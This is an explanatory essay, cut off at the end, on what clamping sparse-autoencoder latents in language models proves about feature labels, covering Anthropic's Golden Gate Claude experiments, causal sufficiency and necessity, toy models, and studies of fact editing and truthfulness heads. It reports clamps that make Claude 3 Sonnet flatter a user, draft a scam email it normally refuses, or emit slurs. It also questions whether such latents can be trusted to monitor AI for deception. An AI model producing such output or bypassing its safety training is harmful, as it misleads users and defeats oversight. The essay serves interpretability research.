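# What Successful Clamping Demonstrations Establish About Feature Interpretations

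## What is clamping, and what did the best-known demonstrations show?

Clamping is a technique from interpretability research, which studies how trained neural networks produce their outputs. A researcher holds one component of a language model's internal activity at a chosen value, whatever the input, and looks at how the output changes. In the work that made the technique famous, the component is a unit of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that rewrites the model's activity as a sum of a few active units from a large dictionary. Many papers call such a unit a "feature", but "latent" is more neutral. Researchers give latents short labels, such as "Golden Gate Bridge" or "errors in code", and often use clamping to support them. If holding the "Golden Gate Bridge" latent at a high value makes the model talk about the bridge, the result supports the label, because the model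 could have responded differently.

Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, published the best-known demonstrations in May 2024. Its earlier paper, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), extracted latents from a transformer (the standard design for language models) with a single layer. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) did the same for Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model then in public use, and clamped latents whose labels ranged from a bridge to flattery. Anthropic suggested in its announcement of the paper, *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model*, that the same techniques might help to monitor AI systems for deception or steer them away from dangerous behaviour. For these uses, a label has to describe correctly both what the latent does inside the model and which texts activate it.

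### How a latent gets its label

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them through a stack of layers. For each token, the model keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. Every layer reads this list and adds its result to it, so partway through the stack the residual stream is the sum of what the earlier layers have added. The list is a vector x, a point in a space with one dimension per entry. The later layers work only from x, so if someone changes x partway through, the rest of the computation proceeds from the changed value.

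Single entries of x seldom mean much on their own. Templeton and colleagues start from two hypotheses about how models represent concepts. The linear representation hypothesis is that a model represents a concept as a direction in this space. The superposition hypothesis adds that a model fits in more concepts than the space has dimensions by giving them directions that are almost at right angles. If both hold, someone who knew the directions could write any x as a sum of a few of them, each multiplied by how strongly its concept is present.

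An SAE is an attempt to learn such a list of directions from data. Its first half, the encoder, computes a value for every latent i:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + aᵢ)

The vector eᵢ and the number aᵢ come out of training, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. So a latent is either off, at zero, or on to some positive degree. The second half, the decoder, uses these values to build an approximation of the original activity:

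x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here b is a constant vector and dᵢ is the direction that belongs to latent i, scaled to length one. Training adjusts all these quantities so as to make the following sum small, on average over a great many tokens:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises latent activity, which drives most latents to zero on any given token, and the constant λ sets the trade-off between the two. Neither term depends on what the later layers do with x. Training therefore finds directions that summarise the model's activity using few latents at a time, but it doesn't establish whether the model computes with those directions. Templeton and colleagues concede something similar when they call their training objective only a proxy for interpretability, their actual goal.

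They trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activity. The difference between the activity x and its reconstruction x̂ is the reconstruction error, x − x̂, which the arithmetic below uses.

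Training an SAE produces latents that are numbered but not named. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), a paper on controlling models with SAEs, therefore treats an SAE as a set of "linear probes without known labels", or detectors whose targets nobody has specified. To name a latent, researchers run a large body of text through the model and collect the passages on which the latent is most active. Templeton and colleagues drew their examples from the top 20 passages for each latent, using public text collections that contain no conversations in the format Claude sees when it talks to users. The passages they print for latent 31,164,353 in their largest SAE cover subjects including a park, a sunset and a fort, and all of them name the Golden Gate Bridge. A person or a model then writes a short description of the latent. Claude wrote most of the descriptions in Templeton and colleagues' long list of safety-relevant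 latents.

A label of this kind describes what a latent responds to, but it may not describe what the latent does. Templeton and colleagues note that a latent could in principle respond consistently to something "and then have no function". They therefore set out to establish two claims about each latent they examined closely. The first, which they call specificity, is that the concept is reliably present in the text when the latent is active. The second, influence on behaviour, is that intervening on the latent produces relevant behaviour downstream.

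To test specificity, they asked another model, Claude 3 Opus, to rate how well each latent's label fitted about a thousand passages that activated it, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). They did this for four latents, chosen because their labels were straightforward. Strong activations fitted the labels very well, and weaker ones less well. The bridge latent, for instance, also responds faintly to other San Francisco landmarks. They found it harder to test whether a latent comes on whenever its concept is present, and offered only a basic check, in which the bridge latent responded strongly to the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages. These checks don't test the second claim, which required an intervention.

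### The arithmetic of a clamp

The methods appendix of Templeton and colleagues describes the intervention in words, and the formula follows in a few lines. First split the model's activity into the part that the SAE reconstructs and the error ε that it misses:

x = x̂ + ε

Now hold latent j at a value c. In the reconstruction, the term fⱼ(x)dⱼ becomes c dⱼ and everything else stays as it was, which gives

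x̂′ = x̂ + (c − fⱼ(x)) dⱼ

The authors leave the error term unchanged, so it goes back in, and the later layers receive

x′ = x̂′ + ε = x + (c − fⱼ(x)) dⱼ

The constant b, the error and the contributions of all the other latents have dropped out, leaving the original activity plus a multiple of a single direction. Clamping is thus one form of steering, which means adding something to a model's activations to change its output. Older steering methods typically start from a behaviour the researcher has already picked and build a vector for it, often from contrasting examples. The SAE instead provides a ready-made set of directions.

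Keeping the error isolates the effect of the clamp. If c equals the latent's current value, the formula returns x exactly, and the model runs as usual. Passing on only the reconstruction would also have discarded up to 35% of the variance, and any change in the output might have come from that loss.

How much a clamp adds depends on the latent's existing value. Suppose the latent's highest value on ordinary text is m and the researcher clamps it to 10m. The clamp adds 10m times the direction at a token where the latent is off, and 9m times the direction where the latent is already at m. The latent's coefficient in the sum is 10m in both places, so any information carried by changes in fⱼ(x) from token to token is lost. Setting c to zero where the latent would otherwise be active removes its contribution. Researchers call this ablation, and the paper also includes some ablation experiments.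 Researchers can also set c to a negative value, which adds a negative multiple of the direction to the sum. The SAE would not produce such a term on any input, because its encoder never outputs negative values.

The clamp holds the other latents fixed only in the calculation of x′. The later layers receive x′ alone, not the latent values, and the latents' directions are not exactly at right angles. A large push along dⱼ therefore also moves the activity somewhat along any direction that overlaps with it. The directions for Alcatraz and the Presidio overlap with the bridge direction, so clamping the bridge latent also pushes the activity, to some extent, towards San Francisco in general.

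Templeton and colleagues apply the clamp to every input at every token position. They state its strength as a multiple of the highest value the latent reached on the SAE's training data, so 5× means five times that maximum. They typically tried multiples between −10 and 10. To get interesting results, they usually had to go outside the latent's natural range, meaning the values it takes without intervention. They suspect this is because they change only one latent, whereas several related latents tend to be active together on real text. At extremes such as 100×, the output typically becomes nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely. Their procedure has become a common reference point, and *Steering LLMs?* uses it two years later.

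### The experiments on Claude 3 Sonnet

With the bridge latent clamped to 10× its maximum, the model began to identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic's announcement includes one such exchange. When asked "what is your physical form?", the model ordinarily replies that it has none because it is an AI model. Under the clamp, it replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge and that its physical form was "the iconic bridge itself".

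A second latent, labeled "transit infrastructure", responds to trains, ferries, tunnels, bridges and wormholes. With this latent clamped at 5×, the model mentioned a bridge in an answer that otherwise wouldn't have included one. The result fits the label, but bridges are only one of the many things the label covers, and a narrower label would have predicted the result just as well.

Templeton and colleagues studied the code error latent more thoroughly, testing what it responds to before clamping it. It activated on a misspelled variable name ("rihgt" for "right") in Python and on similar bugs in C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in English walking directions. It also activated on division by zero and on invalid inputs to functions, so they gave it the broader label of errors in code. They then gave the model a correct Python function that adds two numbers, followed by a call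 to add 1 and 2, and clamped the latent to 3×. The model produced a traceback and an error message that Python cannot add two integers.

The researchers also clamped the latent in the other direction, to −5×, on the version with the misspelled variable. Ordinarily the model correctly predicts that Python will report an undefined name. Under the clamp it gave 3, the answer the code would have returned without the bug. When the researchers added to the end of the prompt the marker Python shows when it is ready for a new line of code, the model rewrote the function with the spelling corrected. They acknowledge that this last result is "somewhat delicate" and depends on details of the prompt. Still, they take its occurring at all as a sign of a deep connection between the latent and the model's understanding of bugs.

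The addition latent activates on the names of functions that add, and also on functions that only call another function that adds. The test prompt defined a function that multiplies its two inputs and asked for its output on 1 and 2. Without clamping, the model worked through the code and answered 2. With the latent clamped at 5×, it answered 3 and explained that the function returns the sum of its inputs.

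These code experiments are stronger evidence than the bridge result. Pushing a model towards a topic should make it bring the topic up, and the first two results show little more than that. The multiplication result can come out as 3 without the word "addition" appearing anywhere. The clamped model gave the answer that would have been correct if the labelled condition had held, and that prediction is much narrower and harder to satisfy by accident.

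Posing as a user, the researchers told the model that they had coined the phrase "Stop and smell the roses". The model normally replies that the saying is old and well known. When they clamped a latent for sycophantic praise to 5×, it called the saying brilliant and the user "an unmatched genius". Other clamps overrode the model's safety training or its usual account of itself. Clamping a latent for scam emails to 10× led it to draft a request for a million dollars that it would normally refuse to write. Clamping a latent for dialogue and assistants to −2× led it to describe itself as a person.

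Clamping a latent for hatred and slurs at 20× made the model alternate between racist abuse and condemning itself for that abuse. The paper notes that this does not mean the model would say racist things in normal operation; one might see the clamp as forcing it to do something it has been trained to resist strongly. The paper does not attach the same warning to the bridge or addition latents, where the output matches the label and is not alarming, even though the intervention is of the same kind.

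The paper presents these results as individual examples, with ordinary and clamped outputs side by side. Anthropic's follow-up, *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), tested 29 latents more systematically. It describes the earlier experiments as "qualitative" and says that Anthropic ran them to verify its interpretations.

### Golden Gate Claude

Later in the week the paper was published, Anthropic put a version of Claude 3 Sonnet online with the bridge latent turned up and let anyone talk to it for 24 hours. Anthropic reported that Golden Gate Claude would recommend driving across the bridge and paying the toll if asked how to spend ten dollars, and would tell of a car longing to cross the bridge on a foggy day if asked for a love story.

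*Golden Gate Claude* (Willison, 2024) records some of the outputs a user saw. The model's first suggestion for naming a pet pelican was "Golden Gate", because of the bird's orange colour and "beautiful suspension cables". Its recipe for chocolate-covered pretzels called for a box of baked bridge bricks and a gallon of seawater, and ended with instructions to pour warm chocolate over the bridge. Users saw an on-screen warning not to expect reasonable responses.

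Anthropic described the intervention as "a precise, surgical change" to the model's activations, in contrast to a written instruction to play a part or further training. It said that being able to find and alter such latents made it more confident that it was beginning to understand how large language models work. "Surgical" is a fair word for the edit, which moves the activity along one direction, but it fits the outcome less well. *Easily Interpretable Summary of New Interpretability Paper* (Mowshowitz, 2024) collected reactions from the time. One user complained that the clamp "breaks the model too much", because the model misread questions as well as drifting towards the topic, and wished for a slider to turn it down.

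In the same collection, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda commented that he thought much of the excitement came from people who had never seen a model steered. He gave Anthropic credit for the size of the model and for some imaginative and abstract latents, but called the advance over earlier steering "a difference in degree not kind". If he is right, the novelty was that an SAE had found the direction without anyone specifying a bridge in advance. Clamping it then appeared to confirm what people expected from the label.

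### From behaviour to use

Templeton and colleagues call their steering results "compelling evidence" that their interpretations of the latents match how the model uses them. The results are persuasive partly because the researchers had written the labels by looking only at texts where a latent was active, then intervened in contexts where it was inactive. The predicted behaviour appeared there too, although nothing in the way they chose the labels guaranteed it. Anthropic went further in its announcement, arguing that because changing the latents changes behaviour to match, they are probably "a faithful part" of how the model represents the world and of how it uses those representations when it acts.

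Both documents also contain reservations that are hard to reconcile with this. Near the end, the announcement concedes that understanding a model's representations "doesn't tell us how it uses them", and that the circuits that involve the latents are still to be found. The paper lists among its possible weaknesses that a latent's downstream effects might differ from what its activation pattern suggests, although the authors had seen no evidence of this. The plainest statement came later, in the abstract of a preprint version that appeared in May 2026 (the 2024 web version has no abstract). There, Templeton and colleagues report that their safety-related latents "causally influence model outputs when manipulated", and then acknowledge that they "lack rigorous methods for evaluating whether our features faithfully capture model computations".

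The two halves of that abstract are compatible, because showing that a direction influences the model under manipulation is different from giving a faithful account of the model's own computation. The conclusion about "use" belongs to the second category. This use claim says that in ordinary operation, without intervention, the model relies on the direction to do what the label says. The clamp at 10× shows what happens when someone forces the bridge direction far beyond its natural range in conversations unrelated to bridges. When a user asks about San Francisco and the latent activates at an ordinary value, does the model depend on that direction to talk about the bridge, or do the demonstrations show only that a hard enough push along it will bring the bridge up?

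## What can a successful clamp prove in principle?

A label such as "Golden Gate Bridge" is only a few words long, but a reader can take at least four claims from it:

- the response claim: the latent responds to the concept, so it comes on when a text mentions the bridge;
- the effect claim: pushing the latent up produces output about the bridge;
- the use claim: in ordinary operation, the model relies on the latent's direction to produce such output;
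- the best-label claim: no rival label, such as "San Francisco landmarks", fits as well.

A clamp tests the effect claim, because the experimenter changes the latent's activation and observes the output. It can't test the response claim, which needs evidence from the latent's activations on texts. On a prompt where the latent is off, clamping it gives the later layers x + c dⱼ. This expression doesn't contain the encoder vector eⱼ, which determines what the latent responds to. If a latent that activated on soup recipes had the same direction dⱼ, a push of the same size would change the model's behaviour in the same way.

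A successful clamp also gives little support to the best-label claim, because rival labels often predict the same output. Templeton and colleagues list the five latents that are most active on the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge". These are the Golden Gate Bridge latent itself and latents for the word "bridge" in many languages, phrases containing "Golden Gate", "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and the names of landmarks. If clamping one of these made the model talk about the Golden Gate Bridge, that output would fit several of the five labels. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, repeated Anthropic's procedure on the open model Llama 3.1 and had trouble telling thematically similar latents apart.

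Clamping can also count against a label, though. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) examines latents whose most activating texts suggested the label "AI self-disclaimer". Steering them made one small model switch to a contemplative voice and another to a collective "we". The label described when the latents activated but missed part of their effect on the output.

The use claim is the hardest of the four to test, and definitions of representation tend to leave it unclear. Ronge and colleagues take their definition from the philosopher Freiesleben, for whom part of a model represents a concept if it becomes active on instances of the concept and if manipulating it changes the role the concept plays in the model's prediction. In Freiesleben's example, part of a network is active whenever the network adds, and removing it leaves the network unable to solve addition problems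 it used to solve. Ronge and colleagues' working version requires only that manipulating the latent change the corresponding concept in the output. A clamp at ten times the natural maximum can meet that condition without removing anything.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort such evidence using a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Its levels, from lowest to highest, are associations, average effects of interventions, and counterfactuals about a particular case. A label written from the texts that activate a feature rests on associations. Steering provides evidence about interventions. They say it identifies "a control handle", which an experimenter can use to change the output but which may or may not be a variable the model computes with. They annotated 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found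 that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. They attribute this to the field's unsettled vocabulary rather than to unreliable findings.

### Sufficiency and necessity at a stated dose

Let z be the latent's value and B the behaviour that the label predicts. Pearl's notation do(z = c) means that someone sets z to c, as opposed to merely observing that it equals c. Sufficiency concerns prompts on which the latent is off. Write b for the rate at which the behaviour occurs on those prompts anyway, and

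S(c) = P(B | do(z = c))

for the rate on the same prompts under the clamp. The latent is sufficient at dose c to the extent that S(c) exceeds b. Necessity concerns prompts on which the latent is on and the behaviour occurs without any intervention. Over those prompts,

N = P(no B | do(z = 0))

is the share in which ablating the latent stops the behaviour. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, adds a useful qualification to each term: ablation suggests necessity "on a distribution", and steering suggests sufficiency "in a context".

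N and S(c) closely resemble two quantities in *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013). The probability of necessity is the chance that an effect would not have occurred without its cause, given that both occurred. N is this probability with "the latent is on" as the cause. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that the effect would have occurred with the cause, given that neither occurred. S(c) differs slightly because it also counts prompts on which the behaviour would have occurred anyway. It is closer to the plainer usage in *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022), which calls Pearl's terminology confusing and uses "sufficiency" for the probability of the effect given the cause.

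Converting one into the other is easy. Suppose the latent is off on 100 prompts, 20 of which show the behaviour anyway, and that 80 show it under the clamp. If the clamp never suppresses the behaviour, it has switched 60 of the 80 prompts that lacked it, which gives

(S(c) − b) / (1 − b) = (0.80 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.75

If the clamp also suppresses the behaviour on some prompts, it must have switched more than 60 of the others, so 0.75 is a lower bound.

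Tian and Pearl point out that neither probability determines the other. In clamping, this is because the two probabilities concern different prompts. Clamping the bridge latent in a conversation about pelicans helps estimate sufficiency, because both the latent and the behaviour would otherwise have been absent. It doesn't help estimate necessity, which requires conversations in which the model was already talking about the bridge.

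In Tian and Pearl's definitions, a cause is either present or absent, but a latent can take many values. A latent at ten times its maximum and the same latent at an ordinary value are different causes, and the first may be sufficient when the second is not, so c has to stay in the notation. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, go further and reserve the word "sufficiency" for values that the latent takes on natural inputs. Under their definitions, a study that validates a label by steering tests only "control".

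Clamping is in one respect a better experiment than most of those Tian and Pearl had in mind. They define a counterfactual by replacing the equation that normally determines the cause with a constant, which is literally what a clamp does. A researcher can also run the same prompt with and without the clamp, whereas an epidemiologist can't observe the same patient both with and without an exposure. If the model always picks its most probable next token, any difference between the two outputs is due to the clamp. The comparison does not, however, establish whether the effect came about in the way the label suggests.

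Biologists have argued for years over the words "necessary" and "sufficient". Anderson and Sternberg (2019), in *A myopic view of "necessity and sufficiency"*, explain how geneticists use them. A gene is necessary for a process if disabling the gene prevents the process. It is sufficient if boosting the gene makes the process happen in excess, or at a time or place where it normally doesn't. Clamping a bridge feature during a conversation about pelicans is a test of sufficiency in this sense. Anderson and Sternberg were replying to Yoshihara and Yoshihara, who had proposed "indispensable" and "inducing" as less misleading terms. They defend the older words as shorthand for the results of two different experiments, and agree that a gene can be sufficient without being necessary. For clamps, "inducing" is a good description because it doesn't suggest that the process normally starts that way.

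In *Claims of necessity and sufficiency are not well suited for the study …*, an essay in The Transmitter, Grace Lindsay writes, "Sufficiency is always a conditional claim". Neuroscientists might call a brainstem structure sufficient for a mouse's cries, although the mouse also needs lungs and vocal cords. More seriously, the result may depend on the state of the circuits between that structure and the behaviour, which experimenters rarely measure. For Anthropic's demonstrations, the conditions include the prompt, the layer, the strength of the clamp and the decision to clamp at every token. Bernard (2020) similarly warns in *Optogenetics* that researchers who activate a cell with light and observe an effect readily conclude that the cell's activity is what produces it.

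### Toy models in which the answer is known

In a toy model, the use claim is true or false by construction, so one can check which tests give the right answer.

Suppose two latents, A and B, each have the value 1 on prompts about the Golden Gate Bridge and 0 on all others, and the model writes about the bridge whenever the two values add up to at least 1. On a prompt about pelicans, the sum is 0. Clamping A to 1 raises the sum to 1 and the model writes about the bridge, so S(1) = 1 against a base rate of 0. On a prompt about the bridge, the sum is 2. Ablating A lowers it to 1 and the model still writes about the bridge, so N = 0. The same is true of B. Each latent is therefore sufficient but not necessary for the behaviour, which stops only when both are ablated.

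Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the same structure as an OR gate. Restoring either input restores the output, but removing only one has no effect. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) extends the result to any number of redundant components and proves that, without further assumptions, neither kind of effect bounds the other. The effect of writing in a value depends on how far it differs from the existing value, while the effect of ablation depends only on the existing value. Neuroscience has a likely example too. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* reports that several studies had argued that the dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampus, is not necessary for retrieving memories. Researchers who planned experiments from those studies alone could have missed that activating it is sufficient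 for retrieval.

Che and Li found a similar pattern in Llama 3.1 8B. They studied abstention, where the model declines to answer because it doesn't know, using a direction that separates questions about known entities from questions about unknown ones. They computed this direction from average activity rather than taking it from an SAE. Copying its value from a question about an unknown entity into a matched question about a known one reproduced 89% of the natural difference in abstention. The reverse copy removed only 7% of it. Che and Li suggest that later parts of the model may compensate for the removal, in which case 7% understates the direction's contribution.

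Now suppose a latent z has a natural maximum of 1. A later component computes max(0, z − 5), and the model brings up the bridge if the result is above zero. Clamping z to 10 gives 5, and the model talks about the bridge on every prompt, so S(10) = 1. At any natural value the result is 0, so S(1) = 0. When the model talks about the bridge in ordinary operation, some other latent is responsible, and ablating this one changes nothing. If this latent still activates only for the bridge, the response claim and the effect claim at dose 10 are both true, but the use claim is false.

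A threshold of 5 can arise from a small overlap between directions. Suppose the later component reads another latent's direction and fires when the activity along it exceeds 1. If our latent's direction overlaps with that one by 0.2, our latent contributes 0.2 at its natural maximum and 2 under the clamp. As long as the other latent supplies 2 by itself whenever the bridge comes up, the extra 0.2 never changes whether the component fires. Templeton and colleagues found that latents with similar directions tend to have related meanings. Any spillover from a large clamp is therefore likely to land on a related concept, so the output can fit the label even when the clamp worked through another latent's direction.

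Che and Li's main example resembles this case. Ferrando and colleagues had reported a latent in the small open model Gemma 2 2B that activates on entities unknown to the model, and had shown that steering with it makes the model abstain. Che and Li set the latent to a high but natural value, near the 95th percentile of its ordinary activity, on 400 questions about unknown entities. Abstention rose by 1.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to 4.2. It rose by 12 points when they used the value reached by the published steering, which was higher than any they observed without intervention. The interval allows for a small effect at natural values, so the match with the toy model isn't perfect.

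Clamping to natural values can also fail to show that a model depends on a latent. Suppose the model talks about the bridge only when the values of A and B add up to at least 2. It now needs both latents, as in the AND gate that Heimersheim and Nanda describe alongside their OR gate. Clamping A to 1 on a prompt about pelicans does nothing, although the model depends on A whenever the bridge does come up. Clamping A to 10 works because the excess makes up for the missing B. Templeton and colleagues give essentially this explanation for their need for large clamps.

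| Test of a single latent | Either of two latents is enough | The model needs both latents | Latent read only above 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clamp to 10 where it is off | Behaviour appears | Behaviour appears | Behaviour appears |
| Clamp to 1 where it is off | Behaviour appears | No change | No change |
| Set to 0 where it is on | No change | Behaviour stops | No change |
| Is the use claim true? | Yes | Yes | No |

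Clamping to 10 gives the same result in all three columns, so it doesn't distinguish the true claims of use from the false one. Ablation alone doesn't either, because it doesn't detect the use of a latent that has a backup. In these models, clamping to the natural value and ablating together give a different pair of results in each column. Real models allow many more possibilities. For example, a latent that has a backup and also needs a partner would fail both tests even though the model uses it.

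### Why a successful clamp is still evidence

The best argument that clamping still has value is that the label is written first, from activations alone, and is, as Ronge and colleagues accept, *a priori* independent of the latent's influence on behaviour. Clamping therefore tests a prediction that could easily have failed. The model could have produced nonsense, changed the subject, or carried on as before. If labels had nothing to do with effects, it would be a remarkable coincidence for the model to match one as specifically as it does when it answers 3, the sum of 1 and 2, for code that multiplies them.

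Coincidence aside, a clamp could also succeed without the model relying on the clamped direction. The label and the direction both come from the model's activity on real text. On passages about the bridge, that activity contains whatever the model has computed about bridges, including whatever makes "Golden Gate" a likely next phrase. Pushing along a direction learned from such passages makes the activity look more like activity on bridge text, so bridge-related output is not very surprising. The argument from independent prediction is therefore very strong against the idea that the label is arbitrary, but much weaker against the idea that the latent merely accompanies the concept.

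Clamping also has advantages over ablation. *Many Are My Names* (2026), an SAE study of the personas that language models adopt, prefers steering because ablation understates a latent's role. The model may hold the same information at several tokens, and can rebuild at one position what an ablation removed at another. Adding a signal avoids this problem, although the paper acknowledges that steering takes the model outside its normal distribution of activity. Ablation can also overstate a latent's role. Anderson and Sternberg compare petrol with the accelerator pedal. A car won't run without petrol, but a full tank doesn't make it go faster than a half-full one. If ablating a latent stops the model from discussing the bridge, the latent might, like petrol, be something the model needs for any fluent answer. Turning the latent up helps to distinguish this case from one in which the latent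 specifically drives the model to discuss the bridge.

Templeton and colleagues also ran a comparison that bears on whether any direction related to a concept would have worked. They took seven cases where clamping a latent had succeeded and where one or two positive and negative examples were enough to find it. They built a "few-shot" probe direction from the same kind of examples by averaging the model's middle-layer activity at the last token of the positive examples and subtracting the average for the negative ones. They then added multiples of this direction to the model's activity, adjusting the strength by hand in steps as fine as 0.1.

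The probe directions steered the model about as well as the latents for gender bias and agreement. For the other five concepts (secrecy, sycophancy, code errors, self-improving AI and making methamphetamine), only the latents steered it usefully. The researchers also couldn't interpret any of the probe directions from the texts that activated them most. This is some evidence that the SAE had found something better than a rough average of concept-related activity.

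This evidence is limited, mostly for reasons the paper gives. The seven cases were ones in which the latent had already worked, so the comparison could not show a latent failing where another direction succeeded. A direction computed from one or two examples will also include a lot of irrelevant detail, and the paper suggests that probes built from more data might do as well as latents or better. Later work supports that caution. AxBench (Wu et al., 2025), a benchmark cited by Che and Li, found that simple baselines outperformed SAEs at steering. Steering well also doesn't establish that the model itself relies on a direction, as the latent with the threshold of 5 shows.

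### How far one success should move a reader

The force of a clamp can be put as a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable a success is if the label is right with how probable it is if the label is wrong. "Right" here means that the use claim is true. Suppose a reader starts with a probability of 0.5 that the label is right, and thinks that a clamp would succeed with probability 0.9 if it is right and 0.2 if it is wrong. The ratio is 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5, and by Bayes' rule

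P(right | success) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.82

A failure would have lowered the probability to 0.11, so the test has real content. But if wrong labels succeed 60% of the time, the ratio falls to 1.5 and the same success raises the probability only to 0.60. The whole disagreement about clamping can be stated as a disagreement about this one number. (Both calculations also assume that the reader would have heard about a failure.)

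There is little data to settle this. The probe comparison gives a crude estimate, if we treat the probe directions as stand-ins for latents that accompany a concept without being the model's own variable. They succeeded in two of seven cases, a rate of 0.29. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.04 to 0.71, which includes both 0.2 and 0.6, and the way the cases were chosen makes the true uncertainty even larger.

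How often clamping succeeds on wrongly labelled latents depends on how the labels are wrong. Some of these latents have no real connection to the concept, and clamping them will almost never produce the predicted output, perhaps 5% of the time. Others are like the latent with the threshold of 5, and a large clamp succeeds on them as often as on a correctly labelled latent, 90% of the time. An overall success rate of 0.2 across wrong labels then means that about 18% of them are of the second kind, while a rate of 0.6 means that about 65% are. These figures are only illustrative, but a reader who accepts 0.2 is assuming that few latents respond to a concept and can push the model towards it without the model relying on them.

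The same assumption limits how much repeating the clamp can prove. Successes on different prompts aren't independent evidence, because a latent that works only above 5 will keep working at 10 on each new prompt. If they were independent, three successes, each with a ratio of 4.5, would raise the probability that the label is right from 0.5 to 0.99. Further successes rule out the unconnected latents, but not those that work only above 5. With the figures above, the probability is 0.82 after one success and can't exceed 0.85, however many prompts the researchers try. On the less favourable assumption, it goes from 0.60 to at most 0.61.

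## Can an edit produce a behaviour through a part of the model that does not normally control it?

One can easily construct a hypothetical latent that influences the output only far above its natural range. Researchers have also found real cases in which an intervention produced the expected behaviour but the obvious conclusion was wrong. Most of these cases involve edits to weights, attention heads or specially trained directions, so they are only indirect evidence about clamped latents.

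### Facts edited where tracing did not find them

Each layer of a transformer contains attention heads, which carry information from one token to another, and an MLP, a small network that processes each token separately. Meng and colleagues argued that MLPs in the early and middle layers store facts such as "Paris is in France". Their evidence came from causal tracing. In this method, a researcher adds noise to the model's representation of "Paris" until the model can no longer give the answer, then restores the activity at one place to its original value and measures how much of the answer's probability returns. Meng and colleagues used averaged tracing results to choose which layer to edit, and their editing method, ROME, reliably replaced one fact with another. That success does not by itself confirm that the facts were stored there.

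If an edit works by overwriting a stored fact, it should work best in the layers where tracing locates that fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation across facts between edit success and the tracing results was slightly negative (−0.13), and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

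Part of the explanation is that at every layer tested except the last, ROME achieved on average more than 96% of the largest possible gain in the new answer's probability. When an edit succeeds at nearly every layer, we can't use its success to tell which layer stores the fact. Hase and colleagues still consider causal tracing a reasonable method, but they object to confirming a location by editing it, because a successful edit there doesn't show whether editing elsewhere in the network would have produced the same change.

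### Truthfulness from randomly chosen heads

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, took a published result that seemed to locate truthfulness in a model and tried to make the evidence for it as strong as possible. They used Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads (32 in each of 32 layers), and TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of misconceptions.

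The original method, by Li and colleagues, trains a simple classifier (a probe) on each head's output to tell true answers from false ones, and keeps the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. For each of these heads, it subtracts the average output on false answers from the average on true answers. Adding a multiple of this difference to that head's output while the model writes makes the model's answers more truthful. Li and colleagues found that editing all the heads did no better.

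Wang and Veitch first compared the 16 located heads with 16 random sets of 16 heads, computing the edits the same way. They scored the answers by truthfulness multiplied by informativeness, because a model that declines every question would count as truthful. Editing the located heads gave much better scores (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and edits to random heads often had no noticeable effect. Many researchers would accept this comparison as a good control.

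The comparison had a weakness, though. The probes and the edits both came from the same activity, so a head with a poor probe would also tend to get a noisy edit. It might be able to control truthfulness and still fail the test because the researchers had pushed it in a bad direction. Wang and Veitch therefore searched for the best possible edit at each set of heads. If o is the combined output of a layer's heads and W is the matrix that writes it into the residual stream, the edit adds

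⟨a, o⟩ W b

to the stream. The vector b gives the direction and is zero outside the chosen heads, while ⟨a, o⟩ sets the strength from token to token. Training adjusts a and b to make true answers more probable and false ones less so.

This training produced a nearly perfect trade-off between truthfulness and informativeness when applied to all the heads at once, and that result served as the standard for full fine-tuning. Trained edits to the 16 located heads did about as well. Trained edits to the random sets often did too, even though those sets had looked unpromising under the simple method.

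Editing 16 heads might allow too much freedom, so Wang and Veitch also drew 24 single heads at random and trained an edit for each. Five matched full fine-tuning, and none of the five had high probe accuracy. If the sample is representative, editing any one of about 210 of the model's 1,024 heads would match full fine-tuning, with a 95% interval of roughly 70 to 430 heads. This would also explain why the random sets succeeded, since a set of 16 would contain at least one such head with probability 1 − (19/24)¹⁶ = 0.98.

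Wang and Veitch conclude that edits of this kind cannot, by themselves, provide evidence for localisation, even when an edit is extremely confined and has the best possible effect. Their conclusion is convincing for trained edits, which can apparently install the behaviour in many places. It is less convincing for the simple edits, which resemble clamping more closely and worked better on the located heads than on random ones. Noisy directions could plausibly explain that difference, but the located heads also kept a slight advantage under trained edits when the researchers scored the probabilities of fixed multiple-choice answers.

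The success of edits to five heads undermines the claim that truthfulness is located in one place in the model. It doesn't show that the model uses none of those heads, because a model can have several components that are each sufficient. Wang and Veitch point out that monitoring truthfulness by watching a few heads would require those heads to be unique, or at least necessary.

### A path that the model leaves idle

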